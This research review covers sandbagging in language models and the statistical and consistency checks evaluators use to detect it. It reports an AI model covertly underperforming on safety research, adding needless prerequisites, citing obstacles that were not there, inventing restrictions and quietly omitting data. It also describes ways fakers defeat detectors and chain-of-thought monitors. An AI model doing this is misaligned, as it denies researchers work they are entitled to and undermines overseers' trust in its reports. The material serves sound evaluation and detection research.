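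A dial setting that worked on one set of questions also did not carry over well to others. The setting meant to produce 60% of the model's original score gave a result 17 points too high on one public test and 11 points too high on another. A model trained this way could get a believable score on a familiar test but miss its target score on a new one.

These results are compatible with Cedar's success because the two teams were looking for different things. The blue team mainly read transcripts and tried prompts, and Taylor and colleagues do not list a count of answer letters among its methods. Cedar might have failed such a count. Cedar was also a much larger model and learned from the weaker model's full probabilities, while Gan and colleagues deliberately used an ordinary method and did the most visible damage when they pushed the score far below that of the model they were copying. Their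 result shows what can happen when someone trains for a low score without taking care over the mistakes, and a determined trainer might take more care. Training against a known check can work very well. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, retrained a sandbagging model twice and cut a text-based detector's AUC from 0.978 to 0.560, close to chance.

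### Who could acquire the skill

A developer that wanted a reassuring score could therefore train away much of the clumsiness that prompted models show when faking incompetence, and so could a bad actor with access to a model's weights. If an evaluator has reason to distrust whoever supplied the model, a transcript without suspicious mistakes is weak evidence that a low score is real. The game can't show how often such an evaluator would be fooled, because it had only one blue team, and both sandbaggers in the main round came from the same original model.

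Whether a model could learn to fail this well without being taught is a separate question. People chose the weaker model for Cedar to copy, supplied its outputs and ran the training. Taylor and Bloom, in *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, an informal commentary by two of the game's authors, stress that evading the output checks "required training". They still think it plausible that monitoring the chain of thought could catch sandbagging in many cases today if models haven't had such training. They also warn, half-jokingly, against leaving a model unsupervised where it could train such a policy into its own weights.

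There is a little evidence about whether a model can learn the skill by trial and error. Before settling on imitation, Gan and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They rewarded the model for landing near a target score and gave it no examples of failure to copy. In three attempts, its score never moved by more than two points. A likely reason is that a model that nearly always answers correctly seldom produces the wrong answers the reward is meant to strengthen.

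Three failed attempts with a small model don't rule this route out, and other researchers have had more success. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a model that learned through reinforcement learning to underperform when it saw a sign that it was being evaluated. Underperforming in response to a sign is probably easier to learn than hitting a particular score, and the mistakes don't have to look natural.

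A model called Willow comes closer to learning to underperform convincingly. The red team first trained it on examples of deliberate underperformance, as it had with Tarun, and then used reinforcement learning to remove the obvious signs. According to Taylor and Bloom, this made Willow harder than Tarun to detect from its transcripts, and it is also more likely than Cedar to represent itself as deliberately underperforming. The blue team never faced Willow because it was not ready in time for the game. People still chose underperformance as the goal and rewarded Willow for hiding it, whereas ordinary training rewards good answers. These experiments can't show whether ordinary training would ever produce the same skill.

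## Underperformance that nobody asked for

Cedar, Tarun and the other sandbaggers discussed so far underperformed because somebody told or trained them to. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had been doing less than it could on the company's own safety research, although nobody had asked it to. Astra is a commercial model that people use for real work, so the case gives some idea of how models underperform when no researcher has designed the behavior.

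### How researchers noticed

OpenAI's staff use Astra in their own research. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account of the report, OpenAI first learned of the problem on 20 August, after several researchers complained about the model's work on safety and alignment. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. One researcher's project on how models sabotage work made no progress for days with Astra, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

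In one published example, from an experiment that trained a model to evade a monitoring system, Astra reasoned that repairing a piece of code might help the experiment, so it withheld the repair and did not say so. Another researcher asked it to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. The Russian business site Инк reports that Astra also left a source describing violence out of a safety evaluation. A researcher who didn't notice such an omission could conclude that a method had failed when Astra had not carried it out.

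OpenAI's automated monitors did not flag this behaviour as misalignment. OpenAI had said at Astra's launch that the model drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well have misbehaved less in these more serious ways, but the count would also fall if the monitors missed more.

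### The same task under two descriptions

Users' complaints are weak evidence by themselves, because people remember the projects that stalled. OpenAI therefore built pairs of coding tasks that had the same technical content and differed only in variable and function names, comments and documentation. In each pair, one version read as safety research and the other as capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. OpenAI used a hidden checklist to measure how much of the work Astra completed.

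Astra completed about 10% of the items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research, so it did roughly 40% less work on the safety versions. Sol showed essentially no gap. This helps rule out the possibility that the new names and comments made the safety versions harder to follow, since Sol should then have done worse on them too.

The low scores on both versions help explain why monitoring missed the problem. Astra completed only about a sixth of the items even when it was apparently trying, so a run that completed a tenth would just look like an attempt at a hard task. OpenAI could see the shortfall only by comparing many runs of the two versions, which a monitor that reads one run at a time cannot do.

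The comparison can also miss underperformance. It measures how much a model's performance differs between two descriptions of a task, so a model that held back equally on both would show no gap.

### What Astra wrote while it worked

OpenAI then removed groups of runs, based on whether Astra had refused and what its chain of thought contained, and remeasured the gap after each removal. IT之家 reports the results.

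| Runs still in the comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from runs in which Astra expressed some ethical doubt but neither refused nor wrote that it would hold back. The older models tested in March 2026, by contrast, stated their intent in almost every deliberate failure. When Astra did write that it had decided to withhold help, it cited safety, and in some cases it also decided not to tell the user.

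The last row doesn't prove that doubt caused the shortfall, because something else about the runs with doubts could have produced both the doubt and the poor work.

OpenAI also looked at its employees' everyday use of Astra. In its chain of thought, the model explicitly decided to secretly withhold help in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. Since the experiment found that most underperformance came without a stated decision, the true rate for safety and alignment requests is probably higher than 0.25%. Ethical doubt was much more common, appearing in 7.9% of safety and alignment requests and 2.9% of capabilities requests. An evaluator who treated every doubt as a warning would have to investigate about one safety request in thirteen, and OpenAI's figures don't show how many of those involved reduced effort.

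### Caution or strategy

OpenAI searched a large body of Astra's reasoning and found no evidence that the model was hiding its abilities, trying to influence decisions about its deployment, or strategically obstructing safety research. The company considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, suggests that Astra finds the tasks "sketchy" but does not want to refuse openly. According to the newsletter Transformer, Williams had earlier warned that Astra might be sandbagging or sabotaging safety tasks "it doesn't like".

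When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap grew by 50%, which fits well with the milder explanation that the model is overcautious. A model planning to obstruct safety research would have no obvious reason to react this way. Much safety research also resembles wrongdoing, since it involves collecting attacks on models or training a model to escape detection, which might be enough to make a cautious model hesitate.

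The search of Astra's reasoning is less convincing. Its chain of thought usually contained no decision to underperform, even in the runs that produced most of the gap, so it could presumably omit a motive too. OpenAI accepts that it can't rule out motives that Astra didn't write down. Mowshowitz is much more worried. He argues that quietly doing worse on safety research is a fundamental form of misalignment, because a model that did so could help misalignment persist into its successors.

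The gap was close to zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to six points as training went on. OpenAI found that one of the automated graders used in that training sometimes scored covert withholding higher than either open refusal or full completion. OpenAI also found a set of fine-tuning examples that made a model more likely to invent restrictions on its permissions or stop work on safety grounds. When researchers subtracted the effect of those examples from the finished model's weights, Astra did more of the safety work and the gap disappeared.

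OpenAI has not established the cause. Further experiments did not show that the examples alone could explain the behaviour, and developers don't ordinarily train models by subtracting weights. Still, Astra's training produced quiet underperformance that nobody had chosen as a goal. This might happen again if a developer penalises refusals and its graders can't tell a half-finished job from an honest failure.

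Excessive caution would be a less alarming motive than self-protection, but a model that quietly did less on a dangerous-capability test because of it would still score too low. Questions about viruses or hacking seem at least as likely to raise ethical doubts as a request to fix a research pipeline. OpenAI's paired tasks measured research work, so they did not test whether models hold back on such questions.

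Astra's behaviour also took much less skill than fooling a careful evaluator, which would require matching a weaker model's score and mistakes across a whole test. Astra did less work and left things out, and some of its excuses were false in ways a researcher could check. The case is good evidence that a model can underperform unasked and get past automated monitors, but it barely helps show whether a model could pass for a weaker one.

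### When a model believes that the test counts

Astra's effort depended on what a task appeared to be for. In October 2026, *Propensities Please* tested whether the same could happen on a dangerous-capability test, though with a model instructed to hold back. The researchers had first looked for a model that would hide its behaviour from evaluators without being told to, but none of the 13 openly available reasoning models they tested did so when faced with a threat such as being decommissioned. They therefore wrote the motive into the prompt of one model, Kimi K2.6. The prompt gave it the goal of helping as many users as possible, warned that developers would modify it if it scored high on a dangerous-capability test, and told it to underperform covertly on such tests.

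The questions were harmless data analysis exercises. In one condition, Kimi answered them without any added framing. In the other, a note before each question presented it as part of a test of whether the model could sabotage research. The note said that Kimi had already got ten answers right and that models that got more than ten right would have that ability removed.

The researchers counted a question as sandbagged if Kimi answered it correctly without the note and wrongly with it, and a second AI model read the transcript and judged the mistake deliberate. Kimi sandbagged on 43% of the questions with the note and on none without it. In about half of the runs, Kimi questioned in its reasoning whether the test was as described, and in nearly all of those it answered honestly. When it accepted the note, it nearly always gave a wrong answer on purpose.

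The researchers then trained Kimi on invented documents that described the test as real and its consequences as severe. After this training, Kimi sandbagged on 96% of the questions with the note and still on none without it. The training also raised the rate from 47% to 86% on versions of the prompt that changed the organisation or the wording of the note.

Because Kimi was following its prompt, these figures don't show how likely a model is to aim for a low score without being told to. They do show that a model aiming for a low score may underperform only on tests it treats as real. An evaluator who sees full effort on a test the model treats as fake therefore learns little about how it will behave on a real one. Evaluators usually try to make tests more realistic so that models behave naturally, but a more convincing test of dangerous capabilities may make such a model more likely to fail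 on purpose.

The same training could help an evaluator who is allowed to fine-tune the suspect model. If the model scores lower on harmless questions once it believes they measure something dangerous, that is evidence that it is willing to sandbag. The researchers point out that an unchanged score would not rule out this willingness, because the training may have failed to change the model's beliefs or the scenario may have offered too little incentive.

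### Reading the chain of thought

Both OpenAI's search for a motive and the judgments about Kimi relied on what the models wrote before they acted. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor but warned that this might not last. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

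One such property is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that the institute tested this with mathematics. Without writing any working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier managed only problems that would take the student about six minutes. Choosing a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly seems to need far less thought, so a model like Astra may be able to sandbag on short questions without leaving any written reasoning.

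Recent models have also become better at controlling what they do write. OpenAI tested this on more than 13,000 tasks, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. For chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions to change its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, while Sol did so in 16.1% and the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The institute asked models to leave out particular content and found a similar improvement, though the models still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests gave models explicit instructions, so they don't show how often a model would censor itself unprompted. But OpenAI found that Astra sometimes wrote much less when told that someone was monitoring its reasoning.

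In one test, a monitor did worse when it was given more information. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which the institute used GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, to look for security violations by the original Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. The reasoning may have contained innocent-sounding explanations for suspicious actions, but nobody has established the cause, and OpenAI did not publish the number of cases. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. At the time, OpenAI allowed the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models.

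GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some of OpenAI's tests, according to the company's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model is also more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work.

The institute still considers chain-of-thought monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out. An evaluator can therefore expect it to be more useful on a hacking task with hundreds of steps than on a multiple-choice biology test.

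## Checking whether the wrong answers look like real weakness

An evaluator who can't access a model's weights or rerun the test can still detect some faking from the scored answers alone. Counting the right answers and how often the model chose each letter takes a few minutes. Judging whether the model missed the questions that a weaker model would miss takes more work, because the evaluator first needs to know how other models did on the same questions.

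### Scores below chance

The easiest check applies to multiple-choice tests and uses only the total score. It works because a model that picks answers without regard to which are right won't, on average, score below a certain level.

Suppose that a test has 100 questions with four options each, and that the right answer is A 30 times, B 25 times, C 25 times and D 20 times. A model that ignores the right answer picks A just as often when A is wrong as when A is right. If it picks A 40% of the time, it should be right on about 12 of the 30 questions whose answer is A. The same reasoning applies to each letter, so the expected share of right answers is:

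(A's share of the key × A's share of the model's answers) + the same product for B, C and D

The model's shares add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the shares in the key and can't be lower than the smallest of them. The model's expected score is therefore at least 20%, the share of the rarest letter, and equals 20% only if the model answers D every time. Gan and colleagues call a score below this floor a one-sided certificate that the model used the right answers to avoid them.

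A guesser could also get 10 or fewer of 100 questions right through bad luck, so the evaluator needs to calculate how likely that is. If the options are in random order, each guess has a 25% chance of being right. The probability of exactly k right answers out of 100 is then C(100, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(100 − k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from 100. Adding this up for every k from 0 to 10 gives 0.000137, or about 1 in 7,300.

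| Right answers out of 100 | How often a guesser scores this low or lower |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 7 |
| 17 | 1 in 27 |
| 15 | 1 in 90 |
| 10 | 1 in 7,300 |

If the order of the options is fixed and one letter is correct less often than the others, a cautious evaluator would use that letter's share of the correct answers in the formula. With a share of 20%, the probability of 10 or fewer correct answers rises to about 1 in 175.

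Scores slightly under the floor mean little. In Gan and colleagues' test, Claude scored 22.4%, just below the floor of 23.7%, and a guesser would do that badly about one time in five. But with lower targets, Claude and Gemini scored 1.2%, which bad luck could not plausibly explain.

A score well below chance is strong evidence that a model is avoiding correct answers, as it is for patients suspected of faking memory loss, but an evaluator should rule out more ordinary explanations first. The grading program may have misread the answers or counted refusals as mistakes. The questions may also contain traps, such as a popular misconception among the options, so that a model with a little knowledge does worse than one with none. To check, the evaluator can give the same questions to a weak model known to be honest. If it also scores below chance, the problem is probably in the test.

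An ordinary low score is not evidence for or against faking. Passing the check doesn't show that a model isn't faking, because a model that is faking can pass by keeping its score above the floor.

Checking for scores below chance doesn't work on many of the tests that matter most. A model has almost no chance of guessing the hidden string in a hacking puzzle, so no score could be meaningfully lower than chance. The check is also weaker on short tests. A model guessing at random on 20 four-option questions gets every one wrong about once in 315 attempts, so a score of zero is weaker evidence of deliberate failure than 10 out of 100 on the same kind of question.

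### What coaching does to the human version

*Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) reports that psychologists first used this check on people who claimed to have hearing problems and later on people who claimed memory loss. *Neuropsychological evidence of a factitious memory complaint* (Binder and Pankratz) describes a patient who complained of severe memory loss and scored significantly worse than chance.

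Jelicic describes a murder case in which a man who had killed his girlfriend said he remembered nothing about it. Forensic scientists had reconstructed the crime, and the police had not told him the details, so it was possible to write 25 two-option questions that only someone who remembered the killing could answer. Ten forensic psychologists then picked the more plausible answer to each question. Five questions were dropped because one option looked more plausible than the other, which left 20. People evaluating AI models could screen their own questions for unequally plausible options in much the same way.

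The man got 14 of the 20 questions wrong. A guesser does that badly 5.8% of the time, and Jelicic mistakenly concludes that there was less than a 6% chance that the amnesia was real. The 5.8% is how often people with real amnesia would score so low. The chance that a low scorer has real amnesia also depends on how common faking is. Suppose four in ten fakers score this low. If half of all such claims are false, about 13% of the people with this score have real amnesia. If only one claim in ten is false, more than half do. The same caution applies to the 1 in 7,300 for an AI model, though a number that small leaves much less room for doubt.

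The check used on people misses many fakers, even those who have had no help. In *Symptom validity testing of feigned dissociative disorder* (2002), 20 students committed a mock crime, pretended to have forgotten it and answered 15 questions about it. Only 40% scored below chance. In *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (2009), Greve, Binder and Bianchini examined the results of 1,032 people with reported injuries, toxic exposure or chronic pain. They found that below-chance scores were more common when people took several tests than when they took one.

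Coaching can defeat the check. In *Symptom Validity Testing for the detection of simulated amnesia*, Verschuere, Meijer and Crombez (2008) asked volunteers to fake total memory loss and then questioned them about their own identity. The check caught 58% of the 19 who had received no advice and none of the 19 whom the researchers had told not to score below chance.

Comparing suspects with real patients worked better. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* (Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues, 2008) used a test of 100 two-option picture questions that looks harder than it is. Patients with head injuries got 97.8 right on average. Healthy volunteers who faked an injury without knowing how such tests work averaged between 85 and 88. That is well below the patients' average but far above the 50 expected from guessing, so a check for below-chance scores would have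 missed most of them. A cut-off that 10% of the patients failed caught 63% of these fakers and 42% of the volunteers who had received advice on avoiding detection.

These were small groups of students with little at stake. Still, the results suggest that an evaluator will usually learn more by comparing a suspect's performance with real weakness than with chance. A language model may also need no coaching, since descriptions of these checks are public and are probably in its training data.

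Checking for below-chance scores won't catch a model that fakes incompetence by copying a real weak model. Unless the questions contain traps, the weak model doesn't score below chance, so a good copy won't either.

### Answers that pile up on one letter

A model faking incompetence can lower its score without looking for the right answer. In a pilot study in April 2026, Cacioli gave three small models 500 questions in each of physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. The prompt told the models to underperform, as if they were much weaker.

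Cacioli expected some scores to fall significantly below chance, meaning about 6% or lower, but the lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%. The two models that mostly ignored the instruction did score as low as 2.4% when Cacioli asked for the least likely answer, so the check works on small models that actually avoid the right answer.

The third model, Llama-3-8B, did lower its scores, but it seems to have done so by favouring certain letters. It spread its answers almost evenly over the ten letters when it was trying to answer correctly, but when it was told to underperform, 31.8% of its answers were E and 26.1% were F. This preference raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points on physics questions whose right answer was E.

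Cacioli measured the pile-up with normalised entropy, which is 1 if a model uses every letter equally often and 0 if it always uses the same one. To calculate it, an evaluator multiplies each letter's share by the logarithm of that share, adds up the results, reverses the sign and divides by the logarithm of the number of options. Llama's value fell from 0.977 to 0.793.

The questions might have caused this, for example if the people who wrote them tended to put tempting wrong answers at E and F. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* by shifting each question's options by a random number of places, so that every option got a new letter. Llama chose E almost as often with the new order (49.9% of its answers) as with the original one (51.2%). With the new order, it got 72.1% of questions right when the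 right answer was E and 4.3% when it was A.

Individual answers were less predictable. Cacioli's threshold, set in advance, was that Llama should give the same letter before and after the move on more than half of the questions if position was driving its answers. It did so on only 37.3%. On 19.7% it chose the same option at its new letter, and on the other 43% it did neither. Llama's preference for E is clear in the totals, but it doesn't explain each answer.

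This is weak evidence for a general check, because only one small model showed a strong effect, and only when directly told to underperform. The size of the effect also varied between the two studies. E made up 31.8% of that model's answers in one and 51.2% in the other, although both used the same 2,000 questions. An evaluator also can't know in advance which letter to watch. When told to underperform, a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, leaned towards J in the pilot, but its most common answer in the follow-up was D.

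Nobody knows how often the check would wrongly flag an honest model. Cacioli warns that other kinds of stressful prompt might also make a model favour one letter, and some honest models do so anyway. In the pilot, Phi-3.5-mini answered J 18.8% of the time when it was trying, nearly twice the rate an even spread would give. Comparing a suspected model with a perfectly even spread would therefore flag many honest models. It would be fairer to compare it with honest models that have similar scores, since a model that doesn't know the answer may fall back on a favourite letter. Gan and colleagues' comparison group gives only limited evidence of what is normal, because all six models in it belonged to the Qwen family.

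Evaluators can get more evidence, without a second run, by breaking the score down by the position of the right answer. A model that doesn't know much physics should do about equally badly whether the right answer is A or E. A gap like Llama's, between 72% and 4%, would be very hard to explain as ignorance of the subject.

If a weak model spreads its answers evenly, a faithful copy of it will do the same and pass. Gan and colleagues' copy answered D too often to match, but they also showed that a faker who knew about the check could remove most of the evidence. In one version of their model, 70% of the answers were D. Cancelling the preference cut this to 13%, and no other letter rose above 35%. However, this also made the model look less incompetent, because its score rose from 52.6% to 73.2%, regaining about half of the marks it had given up.

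Some fakers pass both checks without any training, as GPT-5.6 did when it played a beginner student.

### Scores that drop near a limit

The order of the scores might also be evidence of faking, if a model knows what total it has to stay under. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, worked out what a perfectly rational agent would do in a test of 50 rounds. In each round, the agent picks one of five actions, and more dangerous actions earn more points. The agent wants points, but if its running total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down. If it stays under the limit, they release it and it can collect points freely.

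In Dyer and colleagues' simulations, the agent held back. With a generous limit, it took its most dangerous action for roughly the first five to ten rounds and then mixed in weaker ones. With a strict limit, it switched sooner and relied more on the safest action. An incompetent agent has no reason to get worse as its total rises, so they built a statistical test that uses the sequence of scores to try to distinguish incompetence from deliberate underperformance.

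They tried it only on simulated agents. A language model that receives each question in a separate conversation has no access to its running total, so its scores would not show this pattern. The pattern is more likely in a long task where the model has access to its earlier results, or when someone gives it the total, as when the researchers told Kimi it had already got ten answers right. A model that imitates a weaker one throughout would not show the pattern either.

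### Missing the wrong questions

To judge whether a suspected model's difficulty profile looks natural, an evaluator needs to know how hard each question is. Exam designers work this out with item response theory, which uses one set of answers to estimate both the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers.

In the version that both Gan and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

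P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the difficulty is one unit above the model's ability, the chance falls to 27% when a is 1 and to 5% when a is 3.

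An evaluator can use these numbers to compute a person-fit statistic, which measures how surprising a model's pattern of right and wrong answers is given its ability. The table shows two models that each got three of five questions right. Every question has a discrimination of 1, so the ability estimate depends only on the number of right answers and is 0 for both models.

| Difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Model X | Model Y |
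|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 90% | right | wrong |
| −1.4 | 80% | right | wrong |
| −0.85 | 70% | right | right |
| 0.4 | 40% | wrong | right |
| 1.4 | 20% | wrong | right |

The evaluator finds the probability of model X's pattern by multiplying the probabilities of X's result on each question, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.242. For model Y, the product is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.00112. The two models have the same score, but X's pattern is 216 times as likely as Y's.

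The usual person-fit statistic, l_z, puts this on a standard scale. It takes the natural logarithm of the product, subtracts the average value for honest models of that ability, and divides by the standard deviation:

- average = the sum of P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P) over all questions
- variance = the sum of P(1 − P) × (ln(P / (1 − P)))² over all questions

In this example, the average is −2.61 and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 1.11. The logarithms are −1.42 for X and −6.79 for Y, so l_z is about 1.1 for X and −3.8 for Y. A strongly negative value means the model failed easy questions and passed hard ones. Five questions would be far too few in practice, since a couple of careless mistakes could produce the same result.

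### How well person-fit works

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety test. They were measuring refusals, so a "right" answer was a refusal and "ability" meant how strictly a model refuses. To create sandbaggers, the researchers told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every request, which the researchers call uniform sandbagging. Others sandbagged selectively, becoming more cautious only in the category of harm where they were normally weakest or only when a trigger phrase appeared.

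They set the cut-off at an l_z of −0.87 so that it flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models. The table shows the results for the sandbaggers with three wordings of the instruction.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged | Range across the wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Its weakest category | 28 of 31 (90%) | 80–100% |
| Requests with the trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) | 90–100% |
| Every request | 11 of 31 (35%) | 18–70% |

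Selective sandbagging is easier to detect because the model acts like a strict model on some requests and a lax one on others, and no single level of ability explains both. A model that becomes stricter on every request looks like a stricter model. Each wording had only 10 or 11 runs per row. The 80% comes from 8 runs out of 10, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

To catch uniform sandbagging, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also estimated each model's ability from 40 questions and checked whether the result differed from an earlier estimate by more than the imprecision of such a short test could account for. This flagged 84% of the uniform cases. The two checks together caught 94–97% of sandbagging runs, whichever kind of sandbagging they involved. The researchers give no false-positive rate for the combination, but it must be at least 10%, because person-fit alone flags that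 share of honest models.

If few models sandbag, a 10% false-positive rate can mean that most flagged models are honest. Suppose that 10 out of 200 models sandbag and that person-fit catches nine of them. It would also flag 19 of the 190 honest models, so only about a third of the flagged models would be sandbaggers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to examine a model again, which seems the right use for it.

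Nobody has shown that these detection rates carry over to dangerous-capability tests. Telling the models to be cautious raised their scores, whereas a model hiding a dangerous skill would lower its score. The mathematics is the same whether scores rise or fall, but a model that refuses more requests may leave quite a different pattern from one that deliberately gets biology questions wrong.

Lucky guesses could also make a weak model appear to have hidden ability on a person-fit check. In the formula above, the chance of a right answer falls towards zero as questions get harder, but on a four-option test a weak model still gets about a quarter of the hardest questions right by luck. More elaborate versions of the formula allow for guessing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that these clearly improved the fit on only one of their eight safety tests, but most of those tests aren't multiple-choice.

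An evaluator also needs results from other models to estimate the difficulties, and a new or secret test may have few. Gan and colleagues had only 12 sets of answers. In a simulation of about that size, the estimated order of difficulty had a correlation of 0.93 with the true order, but estimates of discrimination were much less reliable, at 0.60. They therefore used their estimates only to sort questions into easy, medium and hard. They also had to leave out questions that every model or no model had answered correctly, and had usable estimates for 339 of 492 reasoning questions. When an evaluator is testing the strongest model yet, the questions that only that model can answer may matter most, but there would be no data on how hard they are.

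### What a copy would do to these checks

A faker that copies a real weak model can do well on person-fit if the copy is good, because the weak model's mistakes fall mostly on hard questions. Gan and colleagues measured the correlation between difficulty and right answers, which is more negative when a model's mistakes are more concentrated on hard questions. It was −0.60 for the weak model and −0.35 for the stronger model trained on its answers. Removing right answers at random would have given −0.27, so the copy had learned only a little about which questions to miss. It learned much more on tasks that required tools, where its accuracy varied with difficulty in much the same way as the weak model's.

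Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used prompts alone to make models sandbag. They warn that models trained to sandbag may be harder to catch, and they did not test one trained to evade their checks.

The comparison with past ability is different because it doesn't depend on how natural the mistakes look. A model that imitates a weaker one perfectly still gets a low score, and comparing that with an earlier, honest score would reveal the drop. But evaluators often don't have an honest score to compare with, because the model is new or has held back since its first test. They could predict its score from its predecessor's results or its own results in a neighbouring subject, but this is less certain than using its past score in the same subject. A real drop can also have an honest cause, for example if the developer has removed dangerous knowledge from the model since the last test.

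## Asking the same question in different wordings and settings

Questioning a model again gives an evaluator more evidence than a single test. Interrogators look for inconsistencies in a suspect's story, and *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) proposed doing the same with language models. Evaluators have an advantage over interrogators because they can reset the conversation, which leaves the model with no memory of its earlier answer. Some lies are obvious from one answer, as when GPT-3.5, told to lie about the capital of France, answered "New York City". A plausible wrong answer is harder to recognise, and asking again might help.

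### Why a faker might contradict itself

In *Same Question, Different Lies* (2026), Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues turned this idea into a check for sandbagging called Cross-Context Consistency, or C³. They argue that a model without the relevant knowledge should make the same kind of mistake however the question is worded, because the gap in its knowledge doesn't change. A model that is hiding the right answer has to choose how to look weak each time, and those choices may be inconsistent.

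The check uses only the model's outputs and needs no examples of sandbagging to learn from. An evaluator could run it like this:

1. Write several versions of each question that ask for the same knowledge in different words.
2. Put each version to the model in a separate conversation.
3. Convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
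4. Measure the distances between the embeddings of answers to the same question.
5. Average the distances. A high average is a sign of sandbagging.

Lin and colleagues measure cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two embeddings, u and v:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The dot product u · v multiplies each number in u by the matching number in v and adds up the results. The length |u| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in u. Real embeddings contain many more numbers than the two in each example here. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), u · v is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/(5 × 5) = 0.04, and the two texts count as nearly the same. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), u · v is 0 and the distance is 1.

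C³ also works with other measures of consistency, which could help when answers are short. "It is Mars" and "It is Venus" contradict each other, but their embeddings may be close together because the sentences are so alike. An evaluator might do better to count how often such answers disagree.

### One question in five wordings

Suppose an evaluator wants to find out whether a model knows which planet has the shortest day. The answer is Jupiter, which turns once in about ten hours. The evaluator asks:

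1. Which planet has the shortest day?
2. On which planet does a day pass most quickly?
3. Name the planet whose day lasts the fewest hours.
4. Which planet takes the least time to spin round once?
5. out of all the planets where would i get the shortest day?

Five answers make ten pairs. The table shows how many pairs disagree for four imaginary models.

| Model | Answers, in order | Pairs that disagree |
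|---|---|---|
| Ignorant, with a misconception | Mercury, Mercury, Mercury, Jupiter, Mercury | 4 of 10 |
| Ignorant, guessing | Mars, Earth, Saturn, Mars, Venus | 9 of 10 |
| Improvising faker | Venus, Mars, Neptune, Saturn, Venus | 9 of 10 |
| Consistent faker | Mercury, Mercury, Mercury, Mercury, Mercury | 0 of 10 |

The model with the misconception confuses the shortest day with the shortest year, which is Mercury's. It gets the fourth wording right because that one doesn't mention days. Its answers are fairly consistent, as Lin and colleagues would predict, and the improvising faker's are noticeably less so. But the guesser is as inconsistent as the improvising faker, and the consistent faker looks more honest than either honest model. The check therefore works only if ignorant models mostly have stable misconceptions and fakers mostly improvise.

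### Honest models contradict themselves too

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that real ignorance produces such stable answers. It describes a separate method, also called C3, that compares a model's answers in an original context with its answers in altered ones. Across 16 models and six benchmarks, stable answers tended to be correct. This suggests that honest models change their answers more often on questions they get wrong, so a weak model, which gets many questions wrong, will look inconsistent even when it isn't faking.

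This doesn't refute Lin and colleagues' argument, because fakers could still be more inconsistent than weak models. But it means that, as with answer letters, the fair comparison is with honest models that have similar scores.

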